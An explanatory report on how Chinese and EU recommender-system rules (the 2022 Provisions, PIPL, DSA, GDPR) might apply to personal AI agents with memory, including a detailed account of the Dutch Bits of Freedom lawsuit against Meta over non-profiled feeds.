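# What recommender-system rules in China and the EU teach about governing personal AI agents

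## What are recommender systems, personal agents and agent memory?

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks what a person sees online, such as videos, posts or products. A personal agent is an AI assistant that carries out tasks for one person, such as planning a trip or drafting an email to a manager, often using that person's accounts and data. Many personal agents now have memory, which is information about a user that the agent keeps and reuses in later sessions. Recommender systems usually rely on profiling, which Article 4(4) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines, roughly, as automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. An agent with memory gathers much of the same data in a different way.

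China's Provisions on algorithmic recommendation in internet information services (the 2022 Provisions) have been in force since 1 March 2022. They require a personalization switch, a setting that stops a service from using a person's profile to choose what it shows or does. Certain providers must also file details of their algorithms in the algorithm registry of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), China's lead algorithm regulator.

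Since 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has put its strictest duties on very large platforms, meaning platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users that the European Commission has designated. These companies must explain how their recommender systems work, offer a non-profiled option (a feed that does not use profiling), assess the risks of their services and undergo outside audits.

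Lawmakers in China and the EU wrote their recommender-system rules before the leading chatbots had memory. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced a test of memory with a small share of users in February 2024, and the other large providers have since added it. How far the rules can apply to personal agents depends on how similar those agents are to recommender feeds.

### How a feed works

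TikTok's For You page is a good example, because it is the app's home screen and starts adapting before the user has followed anyone. The app first logs signals, which *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) divides into explicit and implicit. Explicit signals are actions users take to express a preference, such as liking a video, following its maker or tapping "Not Interested". Implicit signals are by-products of use, above all how long someone watches before swiping on. TikTok relies heavily on implicit signals, and in its documentation it advises people who want a better feed to "simply use and enjoy the app".

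The system infers a profile from the log, but this profile is seldom a readable list of interests. *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical platform profile as something the company optimizes for matching, retention and sales and stores largely as embeddings. Embeddings are long strings of numbers that place similar users and similar items close together. They encode the fact that a person lingers on cooking videos, but no single entry records this.

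Next comes scoring. A platform has far too many items to weigh each one for each visit, so a quick first pass picks out some candidates, for example from accounts the person follows or from whatever similar users watched. A second model then predicts how the person would respond to each candidate and combines the predictions into one number. Companies differ in the details, but a common form is a weighted sum:

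score = w₁ × P(watches to the end) + w₂ × P(likes) − w₃ × P(taps "Not Interested")

Here P is a predicted probability, and the company chooses the weights w. Suppose the weights are 1, 3 and 10, with the third term subtracted. A cooking video with probabilities of 0.60, 0.05 and 0.01 scores 0.65, and a news clip with 0.40, 0.10 and 0.01 scores 0.60, so the cooking video goes first. If the company raises the weight on likes from 3 to 5, the scores become 0.75 and 0.80, and the news clip goes first even though nothing about the user has changed. The provider's own aims enter the feed through these weights, which users can't see directly.

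Finally, the system logs the person's response to the top-ranked items, and the cycle starts again. It therefore learns mostly about items it has already shown.

Kaplan and colleagues tested this loop with software-controlled TikTok accounts, in five runs for each of three topics: cooking, fitness and sports betting. An account first searched for its topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos on the For You page, watching any on the topic and skipping the rest within two seconds. The researchers next made copies of the account with the same viewing history and ran each through another 200 videos. Some copies skipped everything. Others watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not Interested", using a button reached through the Share menu or a long press.

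Both treatments reduced topic content. The explicit signal usually reduced it more, even though those accounts had just watched the videos they were rejecting. In a last round of 200 videos, some accounts went back to watching the topic, and many of their feeds filled up with it again, more often for cooking and fitness than for betting. The system may have kept the old interest in the profile, or it may have relearned it quickly. The difference may not matter much to the user, because in either case the effect of rejecting a topic often lasted only until the user went back to watching it.

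### How an agent's memory works

A language model on its own keeps nothing from one session to the next. Developers have usually built agents to work the same way, taking a task, doing it and then resetting, according to *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works. Memory requires extra components around the model. The survey divides how memory works into ten stages, though the basic cycle needs only four. Researchers have studied some stages, such as checking an entry before storing it or undoing its effects later, much less than the rest.

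1. **Writing.** The agent, or a separate process running in the background, picks a detail out of a conversation and records it. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, does this during the chat. ChatGPT also has a background process, which OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes as drawing on many past conversations at once and revising what it finds there. After the date has passed, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a note that the user went.
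2. **Storing.** The record may be a list of single facts, a running summary or, in Claude's case, a set of short files arranged by topic. Much of it can be in ordinary language, unlike a feed's embeddings.
3. **Retrieving.** When a new request comes in, software looks for stored material that bears on it. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, this happens when the extra context seems likely to improve the answer, and not every time.
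4. **Using.** The software places the retrieved text in the model's input next to the user's message, and the model responds to both. The model itself stays the same.

In an example from OpenAI's *Dreaming* post, a user asks what equipment an underwater photography setup needs for automatic flash metering. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list and leaves the user to check what fits. With memory, it already has details of the user's camera, housing and two flash models, so it names the trigger that suits one flash and warns that probably no single trigger will work for both.

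The last step can also be an action. Ding and colleagues point out that a stored preference can silently set the defaults of a tool call, the instruction an agent uses to operate other software. If an agent has a note that its user likes aisle seats, it may book one without discussing it with the user. The agent can then write what happens in the new session to memory, so agents have a feedback loop too.

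An agent can remember a user through saved entries or by recalling past chats. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit of five commercial agents, calls the first persistent memory, where the agent puts a fact into a dedicated store, and the second chat history, where it draws on the earlier conversations themselves. In ChatGPT, a saved entry stays when the user deletes the chat it came from, while details drawn from chat history can change as the system updates what it treats as useful. ChatGPT's newer design makes the distinction less clear because it keeps a continually updated summary instead of the explicit list. Claude keeps the two separate. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists the search of old chats as a separate feature for paying users, with its own off switch.

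Entries also differ in who started them. A user can tell an agent to remember something, or the agent can save a detail unprompted. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes saved memories as things the user explicitly asked ChatGPT to keep. That description is hard to reconcile with *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026; cited by Jarin and colleagues), which found that users had not initiated 96% of the ChatGPT memory entries it studied and that 28% of entries contained personal information. OpenAI's main help page is closer to what the study found because it also counts details that ChatGPT saves by itself.

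These two kinds of memory entry only partly match the two kinds of signal in a feed. Entries the user requests resemble explicit signals, and entries the agent makes on its own resemble implicit ones. But the agent's own entries can also record preferences the user stated openly. For example, someone asking for a recipe may mention being vegetarian without saying they want the agent to keep that on file for the next year.

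### Which assistants have memory on by default

As of late 2026, Claude's memory is on by default for individual users, on the free plan and both paid plans, and off by default for organizations' accounts, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Claude also leaves sensitive subjects such as health, ethnicity, religion and politics out of its memory unless the user opts in.

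Recall of past chats in Google's Gemini app is also "on by default", according to *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*, Google's announcement for Canadian users. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out 'Past Chats' personalization to free users* (2026) reported in February that the feature was reaching free users around the world. Microsoft's Copilot also saves memories by default, according to a help page with instructions for people with a Microsoft 365 account. The page says that Copilot asks before it saves something that seems important, which would make it more cautious than the others, but also that what Copilot infers from chats becomes memories.

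OpenAI's help page describes what ChatGPT does when memory is on, but not whether it is on by default. Jarin and colleagues, who ran their tests in June and July 2026, list ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and the companion app Replika as having memory on unless the user opts out, with the French company Mistral's assistant as the exception.

Europe may be different. In June 2025, OpenAI extended recall of recent chats to free ChatGPT users. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings longer-term memory feature to free ChatGPT users* (2025) reported that people in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland saw a prompt first, while elsewhere the feature came on automatically for anyone with memory enabled. BGR, a technology news site, described it more simply that month as on by default everywhere except the EU. Both reports predate the 2026 redesign of ChatGPT's memory, so they are weak evidence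 of what a new European user finds today.

### How feeds and agents compare

Feeds and agents both work from a profile of the user that the user did not write, or wrote only in part, and both belong to companies with interests of their own. Microsoft, for example, may use conversation history from personal Copilot accounts to tailor advertising. Users can stop this by turning personalization off, but a separate setting controls whether personalized ads appear at all. Liu and colleagues expect companies' interests to be a bigger problem in assistants than in feeds, because an assistant may offer only one or two options, in the tone of advice, where a search page would show a list with the adverts marked. This is a position paper's argument about where the market is heading, not a measurement.

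Outsiders also find both kinds of system hard to inspect. Kaplan and colleagues had to run TikTok on simulated phones and intercept the app's network traffic. Jarin and colleagues invented users with odd personal details, so that any such detail an agent later produced almost certainly came from memory. The companies do let users see some of this information, and an agent's memory can be much easier to read than anything a feed provides. Claude's users, for example, can open and correct each topic file. But OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's memory summary leaves things out, and that the sources displayed under an answer may not include everything that shaped the answer.

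A feed has to infer what people want from their clicks and pauses, whereas people can tell an agent directly, including things no click could express. Liu and colleagues give the example of someone who wants nothing emotionally intense this week, or who wants a quiet hotel near a venue rather than a photogenic one. Conversation gives users far better control than a "Not Interested" button. But they also disclose more about themselves, and an agent that follows several parts of someone's life may infer things they never told any single service.

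Reach is the next difference. A feed's profile mostly comes from one company's app, but an agent's memory can draw on many sources:

- ChatGPT can use files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region.
- Copilot can use activity from Bing, MSN and the Edge browser.
- Meta's assistant shares what it remembers across accounts that a person has linked in the same Accounts Center.
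- Gemini can connect to Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, Search, Maps and YouTube history. Google made this opt-in when it introduced the feature, at first for paying adults in the US.

An agent can also send an email or make a purchase, and may do so based on a note from months ago, whereas a feed that misjudges someone shows them a video they can swipe away. Claude's memory is already shared in both directions between ordinary chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks, at least when Cowork runs in the cloud. If a user has mentioned in chat who their manager is and how she likes updates written, they don't need to repeat it when they ask Cowork to draft one. Ding and colleagues stress that old records can also authorize actions. For instance, a stored credential can keep giving an agent access to an account long after the user meant that access to end.

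## What do China and the EU require of recommender systems?

China and the EU each regulate recommender systems mainly through two laws. China has the 2022 Provisions and Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), its general data-protection law. The EU has the DSA and the GDPR, chiefly Articles 21 and 22 of the GDPR. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), in *Translation*, give the 2022 Provisions in English, and Toner, Creemers and Webster (2021), in *Translation*, give the August 2021 draft. The final text dropped some of the user rights that the CAC had proposed in the draft.

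The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) is a much longer law that also covers illegal content and online marketplaces, so only a few of its articles concern recommender systems. EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, lists it as in force.

| Duty | China | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users how recommendations work | 2022 Provisions, Art. 16: give clear notice and publish the basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms | DSA, Art. 27: set out the main parameters, and any options for changing them, in the terms and conditions |
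| Let users turn personalization off | 2022 Provisions, Art. 17, and PIPL, Art. 24: an option that does not target personal characteristics, or a convenient way to switch off or refuse | DSA, Art. 38: at least one non-profiled option for each recommender system; GDPR, Art. 21: a right to object to profiling |
| Let users delete tags | 2022 Provisions, Art. 17: functions for choosing or deleting tags | No equivalent in the DSA |
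| Account for decisions with major effects | 2022 Provisions, Art. 17: explain and accept liability; PIPL, Art. 24: a right to an explanation and to refuse a fully automated decision | GDPR, Art. 22: no fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, subject to exceptions |
| Avoid addictive or deceptive design | 2022 Provisions, Art. 8: no models that lead users to addiction or excessive consumption | DSA, Art. 25: no interfaces that deceive or manipulate; Arts. 34–35: assess and reduce risks to well-being |
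| Price fairly | 2022 Provisions, Art. 21, and PIPL, Art. 24: no unreasonable differences in price or other terms | No equivalent in the DSA |
| Protect gig workers | 2022 Provisions, Art. 20: protect pay, rest and holidays when dispatching work | No equivalent in the DSA |
| Report on or assess the system | 2022 Provisions, Arts. 24 and 27: file details with the CAC and carry out a security assessment | DSA, Arts. 34–35: assess and reduce systemic risks |
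| Accept outside checks | 2022 Provisions, Art. 28: inspections by the authorities | DSA, Arts. 37 and 40: yearly independent audits, and data access for regulators and approved researchers |

### Turning personalization off

Article 17 of the 2022 Provisions gives companies two ways to comply. They can offer users a choice "to not target their individual characteristics", or a convenient option to switch off algorithmic recommendation. If a user switches it off, the company must stop the recommendation service immediately. The company chooses which option to build, so a video app could comply by letting users choose a less personal feed or, on a literal reading, by letting them turn off the recommended feed entirely. PIPL Article 24 gives a similar choice to companies that use automated decisions to push information or marketing to people.

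Article 38 of the DSA does not allow the second approach. A very large platform must provide an option not based on profiling for each of its recommender systems, so if an app has a home feed and a separate page of suggested accounts, both need one. The EU rule is also more clearly defined, because it uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, while the 2022 Provisions do not define "individual characteristics". It is therefore somewhat unclear, for example, whether a Chinese feed sorted by the user's city still counts as personalized.

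China's switch applies to many more companies, however, because Article 17 has no size threshold. A news app with five million users must offer the switch in China, but an equivalent app in the EU falls far below the DSA's threshold of 45 million and needn't offer a non-profiled option. Its users can still object under Article 21 of the GDPR to profiling that the company justifies by its own "legitimate interests". The company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue, and for direct marketing it must stop in every case. If the company relies on consent rather than legitimate interests, the user has to withdraw that consent, and if it relies on a contract with the user, Article 21 may not help.

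All of these rules let a company leave personalization on until the user opts out. According to *The effect of the Digital Services Act (DSA) on recommender systems*, a repost of an article from the news site Euractiv, EU lawmakers considered a proposal to stop services such as Facebook and Instagram from personalizing feeds unless people opted in. The proposal failed, and the duty to offer one option without profiling went ahead. The DSA is stricter about advertising. Article 26 bans platforms from targeting ads through profiling that uses sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, and Article 28 bans profiling-based ads to users the platform knows with reasonable certainty are minors.

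Articles 17 and 38 both concern what the system uses to choose items. Neither requires a company to stop collecting data about a user who has switched personalization off, or to delete the existing profile. Under these two articles alone, a platform could keep recording how long someone watches each video in the non-profiled feed and use those records if the person switches personalization back on. Data-protection law may forbid this in some cases, but the user would have to rely on that law rather than the switch. A successful objection under GDPR Article 21 is stronger here because it applies to the profiling itself.

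### Deleting tags

Article 17 of the 2022 Provisions requires providers to let users choose or delete the tags used to personalize their recommendations. A tag is a label that a system attaches to a user, such as "cooking" or "sports betting". Someone who has given up gambling could, in principle, delete the betting tag and still get cooking videos.

Article 38 of the DSA only lets the same person leave the profiled feed altogether, which means losing the cooking videos along with the betting ones. Article 27 comes a little closer by requiring platforms that offer several ways of ordering a feed to let users choose among them at any time, through a control they can easily reach from the feed. But it applies only to options the platform already has, and none of them has to let users control individual interests.

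The nearest EU equivalent, Article 17 of the GDPR, gives people a right to have their personal data erased, which can include what a company has inferred about them. But the right has conditions and exceptions, and a company normally has a month to answer a request, whereas China requires a function that users can operate themselves.

The Chinese right may still be weaker than it sounds. The draft would also have let users revise their tags, but the CAC dropped this from the final version, so users can delete a wrong tag but have no stated right to correct it. Platforms also store much of a profile as embeddings, which have no entry marked "betting", so the interest could remain in the system after the tag is deleted. Article 17 mentions only tags. A regulator could read the word broadly, but a company that deletes the tag and leaves the embedding unchanged could plausibly argue that it has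 complied.

### Disclosure and explanation

Article 27 of the DSA requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. The explanation must include at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. The law firm Freshfields gives watch history, time spent, location and user ratings as examples. A company whose feed scores videos by predicted viewing, likes and "Not Interested" taps would have to name these signals and explain why some count for more than others. It is not clear that the company would have to publish the weights.

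The version of the law that the Euractiv article describes would have required more disclosure, including the relative weight of each parameter and what the system optimizes for. The final minimum list includes neither. Without the objective, even an accurate list of signals may not show users whether the company is trying to maximize their satisfaction, the time they spend or its sales.

China's Article 16 does require providers to disclose the objective. They must tell users clearly that they use algorithmic recommendation, and must publish its "basic principles, purposes and motives" along with its main mechanisms. But they need only publish this "in a suitable manner", and the article sets no minimum content. A company could probably comply with a sentence about helping users discover things they like. As written, the Chinese duty is broader than the EU's but less exact.

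China and the EU both have separate rules for automated decisions with serious consequences, such as refusing someone a loan. China's August 2021 draft would have let users demand an explanation and a remedy if they believed an algorithm had a major influence on their rights and interests. The final Article 17 requires providers to explain "according to the law" but no longer gives users the right to demand an explanation. PIPL Article 24 partly makes up for this by giving people a right to an explanation of decisions that have a major influence on them, and a right to refuse decisions made only by automated means.

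GDPR Article 22 bars fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects unless a contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person has explicitly consented. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can ask for a human to step in and can contest the result. In China, by contrast, it is up to the person to refuse such a decision. Neither rule is likely to apply when a recommender chooses the next video, because that choice rarely has such a serious effect.

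### Addiction, deceptive design and pricing

Article 8 of the 2022 Provisions forbids models that lead users to addiction or excessive consumption, and Article 18 forbids providers from using recommendations to lead minors into online addiction. The DSA has no such ban, but it requires very large platforms to assess risks including "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being" and to take reasonable and effective measures against those they find.

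China's rule is stricter in form, but it doesn't define addiction or excessive consumption. This leaves companies with little guidance on how to tell a feed that people enjoy from one they can't stop using, and the two can look much alike. Under the EU approach, the company has to make that distinction itself and write down its reasons, which gives auditors and the European Commission something specific to dispute. The company also makes the first judgment of how serious the problem is.

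DSA Article 25 prohibits platforms from designing their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users or materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The Commission may issue guidelines on practices such as giving one choice more prominence, asking again after the user has already chosen, and making a service harder to leave than to join. All three could affect a personalization switch. However, Article 25 does not apply to practices that the GDPR or the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices already covers. A misleading request for consent to profiling may therefore fall to data-protection authorities rather than the DSA's enforcers. China's 2022 Provisions have no general ban on deceptive interfaces, though their Article 17 requires the off switch to be convenient.

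China restricts personalized pricing more than the EU does. Article 21 forbids unreasonable differences in prices and other terms based on consumers' preferences or buying habits, and PIPL Article 24 has a similar ban. A shop that charged a loyal customer more because its system predicted that she wouldn't compare prices would probably break both. The DSA does not cover pricing, and EU consumer law requires online traders to tell buyers when they have personalized a price by automated means but does not generally forbid them from doing so.

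### Filing, risk assessment and audits

China's filing duty applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", roughly those that can shape what the public thinks or move people to act together. The 2022 Provisions do not define either term. Under Article 24, providers of these services have ten working days from launch to submit the algorithm's type, its field of use, a self-assessment report and the information they intend to publish. They must report any change within ten working days.

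If the documents are complete, the authorities then have 30 working days to accept the filing, publish it and issue a number, which the provider displays on its site or app with a link to the public information. Formally, this is registration rather than licensing, because the service is already running and the only stated test is whether the documents are complete. But Article 27 also requires a security assessment for the same providers, and Article 28 lets the authorities inspect any provider and order corrections by a deadline.

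The EU selects companies by size, using a threshold of 45 million monthly users, or about a tenth of its population. The Commission can adjust the threshold if the population changes by 5% or more. The strictest duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a company of its designation. They can end if the service stays below the threshold for a full year.

From then on, Article 34 requires a risk assessment at least once a year, and also before the company launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. It must cover four groups of risks:

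- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including privacy, free expression and consumer protection
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm related to gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being

The company has to consider how its recommender systems affect each of these risks. Article 35 requires it to take measures to reduce them, which may include testing and changing those systems.

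Article 37 adds a yearly audit, which the company pays for. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the same matters in the previous 12 months, have audited it under the DSA for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the company has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so. The company must publish its risk and audit reports within three months of receiving the audit, but it may remove confidential information first.

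Article 40 requires very large platforms to give regulators the data they need to check compliance and to explain how their recommender systems work and how they test them. Researchers can also get data if a national regulator approves them. They must be affiliated with a research organization, be independent of commercial interests and study systemic risks in the EU. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets, but it has to propose another way of providing suitable data.

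Providers in China must keep network logs and give the authorities technical and data support. The 2022 Provisions don't require an independent auditor or give outside researchers access, so a provider's self-assessment goes mainly to the state. An EU platform's assessment also goes to an auditor and, in edited form, to the public.

### Who enforces the rules, and what a breach can cost

| Rule | Who must comply | May personalization be on by default? | Who enforces | Maximum penalty |
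|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 Provisions, Arts. 8, 16 and 17 | Every provider of algorithmic recommendation in mainland China | Yes | CAC, with the telecoms, police and market regulators | The penalty in other laws, if there is one; otherwise 100,000 yuan and a suspension of updates |
| 2022 Provisions, Arts. 20 and 21 | Providers that dispatch workers or sell to consumers | Yes, but without unreasonable price differences | The same bodies | The penalty in other laws |
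| 2022 Provisions, Art. 24 | Providers able to shape public opinion or mobilize people | Yes | The same bodies | As for Arts. 8, 16 and 17 |
| PIPL, Art. 24 | Organizations that use personal information for automated decisions | Yes | CAC and other departments | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover |
| DSA, Arts. 25 and 27 | Online platforms, except most micro and small companies | Yes | National regulators, and the Commission for very large platforms | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
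| DSA, Arts. 34, 35, 37, 38 and 40 | Very large platforms | Yes | The Commission | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| GDPR, Art. 21 | Organizations that decide how to use personal data | Yes, until the user objects | National data-protection authorities | €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| GDPR, Art. 22 | The same organizations | Not for fully automated decisions with significant effects, unless an exception applies | National data-protection authorities | The same as for Art. 21 |

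The two fines for breaking China's personalization rules differ greatly in size. The 2022 Provisions are a departmental rule, which ranks below a statute, and Chinese law limits the fines that such rules can set. The CAC raised the maximum from 30,000 yuan in the draft to 100,000 yuan (about €12,000) in the final version. Article 31 imposes this fine only where no law or administrative regulation sets a penalty. PIPL's requirements for the personalization switch largely overlap with those in the Provisions, so a company that refuses to offer one could face the far larger PIPL fine. The smaller fine probably matters most for duties found only in the Provisions, such as filing.

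For a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million under the DSA and €400 million under the GDPR. Under PIPL it could reach €500 million if Chinese regulators counted worldwide turnover, which the statute neither requires nor rules out. The Commission can also charge up to 5% of average daily turnover, here about €1.4 million, for each day that a company ignores a decision. In grave cases, or if a provider refuses to make corrections, Article 31 lets Chinese authorities suspend the provider's information updates. For a news or video app, even a short suspension could cost much more than 100,000 yuan.

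China and the EU also differ in procedure. Before the Commission can find a breach of the DSA, it must send the company its preliminary findings (its provisional view that the company has broken the law) and give it at least 14 days to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase any fine. China's 2022 Provisions let officials order corrections by a deadline but contain no comparable stage for the company to reply.

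### What the rules are for

Article 1 of the 2022 Provisions lists the promotion of socialist core values ahead of national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens. The draft had listed it last. In its official explanation of the rules, quoted in an analysis on a website of the Washington think tank CSIS, the CAC warned of risks to "ideological security, social fairness, and the lawful rights and interests of internet users". The Provisions devote a chapter to protecting users, but they also serve to control what the public sees.

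Article 6 requires providers to "uphold mainstream value orientations", and Article 11 requires them to prominently display content that reflects those values on home screens, in lists of trending searches and in pop-up windows. Article 14 forbids providers from manipulating rankings to influence public opinion. Together, these articles stop providers from steering public opinion for their own purposes but require them to favor officially approved views.

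The Chinese rules also aim to protect gig workers, an aim the DSA doesn't share. Article 2 of the 2022 Provisions counts dispatching as a type of algorithmic recommendation, so the same rules cover a video feed and the software that sends a courier to the next delivery. Article 20 requires companies to protect workers' pay, rest and holidays, and to improve the algorithms that assign orders and set pay and working hours. The EU covers this in a separate directive on platform work, adopted in 2024.

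The DSA's stated aim is a "safe, predictable and trusted online environment" that protects fundamental rights. The DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* describes the act as the first supranational regulation to address users' control over recommender systems. Article 38 reflects this concern with users' autonomy. Articles 34 and 35 have a wider purpose, since a feed can harm an election even if every user has freely chosen it.

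So the EU also has an interest in public opinion, and its rules give the authorities some influence over ranking. Under Article 36 of the DSA, if a board of national regulators recommends it, the Commission can require very large platforms to act against a serious threat to public security or public health for up to three months at a time. The DSA leaves the choice of measures to the platform, requires attention to free expression and does not name views that platforms must promote, though critics can reasonably worry about how a future Commission might use this power.

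These aims affect what a user gets after turning personalization off. The feed then has to be ordered by something other than the user's profile, such as popularity, date or an editor's choice. In the EU, the company chooses the replacement because Article 38 does not specify one. The company also chooses in China, but Article 11 still applies to the home screen, and officially favored content may be most prominent in the less personal feed.

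## Can people find the switch, and does it stay off?

Personalization can be on by default in both China and the EU, so users' ability to avoid it depends on where companies put the switch and whether it stays off. In January 2022, the day after the CAC published the final 2022 Provisions, Quartz quoted Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong. Zhang expected that most users would never learn of the opt-out because apps often bury it in their privacy settings. She also expected that few people would bother to use it.

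A more prominent switch helps people who don't know they have a choice, but it may do little for people who know and don't mind the profiling. The disputes since then have mostly been about a third group, people who want a less personal feed but have trouble finding it or keeping it.

### China's switches in 2022

On 2 March 2022, the day after the Provisions took effect, the Chinese news site Guancha published an article by Xiong Jie, an IT professional who had looked for the new switches (available in English from CSIS as *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*). Xiong found that the main internet companies had all added one, but needed a fair amount of time to find it in several of the biggest apps. Xiong thought the companies had an obvious motive for making the switch hard to find, since a function most users can't find might as well not exist. Xiong suggested that regulators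 consider requiring users' express permission before any personalization.

Xiong tested the switch on Taobao, a shopping app, and on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, which put the switch in a "privacy center". Turning personalization off on Zhihu stopped the personalized items, but by Xiong's rough count, the "Select" page then showed no more than three new items a day. Answers from many days earlier kept coming back, and sometimes the same item appeared twice on the first page. Zhihu had plenty of other material it could have used, including a "Hot List" of its most visited content, but none of it appeared on the page.

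Xiong suspected that Zhihu was deliberately making the less personal feed worse so that people would switch back. Zhihu may also have built the page around personalization and had nothing ready to replace it in the first days of the new rules. Xiong's test can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, Zhihu may have complied with Article 17 of the Provisions, which sets no standard for what remains after a user opts out.

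The evidence from China is thin. Xiong's article is one person's account of a few apps in the first days of the rules, and it gives detailed results only for Zhihu. It doesn't cover Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) or WeChat, and it doesn't say whether any app later turned personalization back on by itself. The apps have also had years to change, especially during the CAC's 2024–25 campaign on algorithms.

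### How Meta's apps undid the user's choice

The evidence from the EU is much more detailed, mainly because of a lawsuit in the Netherlands, where about 9.9 million people use Facebook and 8.2 million use Instagram. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, served a summons on Meta in September 2025. According to the summons, Meta has offered a chronological feed on both platforms since March 2022. The group complained that people had trouble finding this feed and couldn't keep it on.

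The apps returned to the profiled feed whenever a user closed and reopened them, so someone who wanted Instagram's chronological feed had to select it again each time. Users also had to go back to the profiled feed to reach their direct messages or activity overview. They could sort the comments under one post chronologically, but the comments under the next post would again appear in Meta's chosen order.

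Bits of Freedom and other groups first complained to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, in April 2025, because Meta has its European headquarters in Ireland. Then the Dutch government fell, and the Netherlands called an election for 29 October. In *What a Dutch Court Ruling Against Meta Signals for Private DSA Enforcement* (Jahangir, 2025), Rejo Zenger of Bits of Freedom explains that the group couldn't wait months for a regulator. It chose summary proceedings, a fast procedure for urgent cases, and got a ruling ten days after the hearing, but the ruling applied only in the Netherlands.

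### The ruling of 2 October 2025

The Amsterdam District Court considered separately how easy the non-profiled option was to reach on each screen. CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose*, a summary by a civil-society project, gives the results:

| Screen | How users reached the non-profiled option | Did access meet the DSA's standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram home, iPhone and web | Tap "For You" and choose another feed | Yes |
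| Instagram home, Android | Behind the Instagram logo | No |
| Instagram comments | Tap the label and choose another order | Yes |
| Instagram Reels (short videos) | Behind a logo or label, or visible only after a swipe | No |
| Facebook home | Through the menu, on a separate page | No |
| Facebook comments | Change "Most relevant" to "Latest" | Yes |
| Facebook Reels | No such option | No |

Meta pointed to Facebook's search page as an alternative to the profiled Reels feed, but the judge did not accept it. Searching requires people to know what they want, so a search page doesn't replace a recommender system, which chooses for them.

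The judge then considered the resets under Article 27(3) of the DSA, which gives users a right to select and change their "preferred option" at any time. Choosing the chronological feed takes an active step, so the judge inferred that people who do it have generally thought about it. Moving from the home page to Reels, or closing the app, is not a decision to undo that choice. A setting that users have to select again at every visit is therefore not a "preferred option" under Article 27(3).

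The resets also broke Article 25, the ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces. According to DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025), the judge found it plausible that having to repeat the same choice leads to choice fatigue, where people get tired of choosing and accept whatever the app shows them. The judge called this a "dark pattern". Article 25 doesn't contain the term, but recital 67 of the DSA uses it for designs that impair people's choices "either on purpose or in effect". Under that definition, Bits of Freedom didn't have to show that Meta intended to wear its users down.

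The judge found choice fatigue plausible without data on how many people had chosen the chronological feed and later given up, which these fast proceedings did not require. The argument from Article 27(3) is stronger because it doesn't depend on how users react, since an app that resets a preference has failed to respect it even if every user selects it again.

The court gave Meta two weeks to preserve users' choice across sections and sessions, and to make the option "directly and easily accessible" on the four failing screens. Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. The judge refused to order Meta to label its feeds as "Profiled", add pop-ups or disclose more about how it ranks posts.

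The court also did not rule on the loss of direct messages. *Ineffective by design*, Fabbri's detailed account of the case for the DSA Observatory, lists missing functions among the arguments the court accepted. But DLA Piper reports that the judge did not decide this point because Bits of Freedom had not asked for an order on it, and the later appeal ruling confirms this.

### Meta's objections and the redesign

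Meta argued that any order should apply only until the election, because the matter would no longer be urgent afterwards. It also argued that the changes were so radical that they would take six to twelve months. Fabbri points out that if the court had accepted both arguments, Meta would never have had to change anything, and takes this as a sign that the company did not intend to comply. That inference may be too strong, since lawyers often make inconsistent arguments in the hope that one succeeds.

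Meta's other objection was that the European Commission and the regulators should handle such questions, not national courts. Zenger replied that the DSA puts no enforcement route above the others, and Fabbri also considers the objection legally unsound. However, EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026) reports that Meta made the changes only in the Netherlands, so Dutch users got a lasting choice while Belgian users, covered by the same law, were left with the old design. Meta could have avoided this by changing the apps everywhere.

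Meta appealed and asked for more time, telling the court that the work affected the core of both apps, needed privacy and security checks and testing, and depended on approval from Apple and Google. Bits of Freedom had argued in its summons that two weeks was enough, because X, Bluesky and LinkedIn already had lasting settings and Instagram's website had an accessible switch. In an interim ruling on 28 October 2025 (*ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2025:2886*), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal accepted that a quick temporary fix would save little time and carry much greater risks, and it suspended the order until 31 December.

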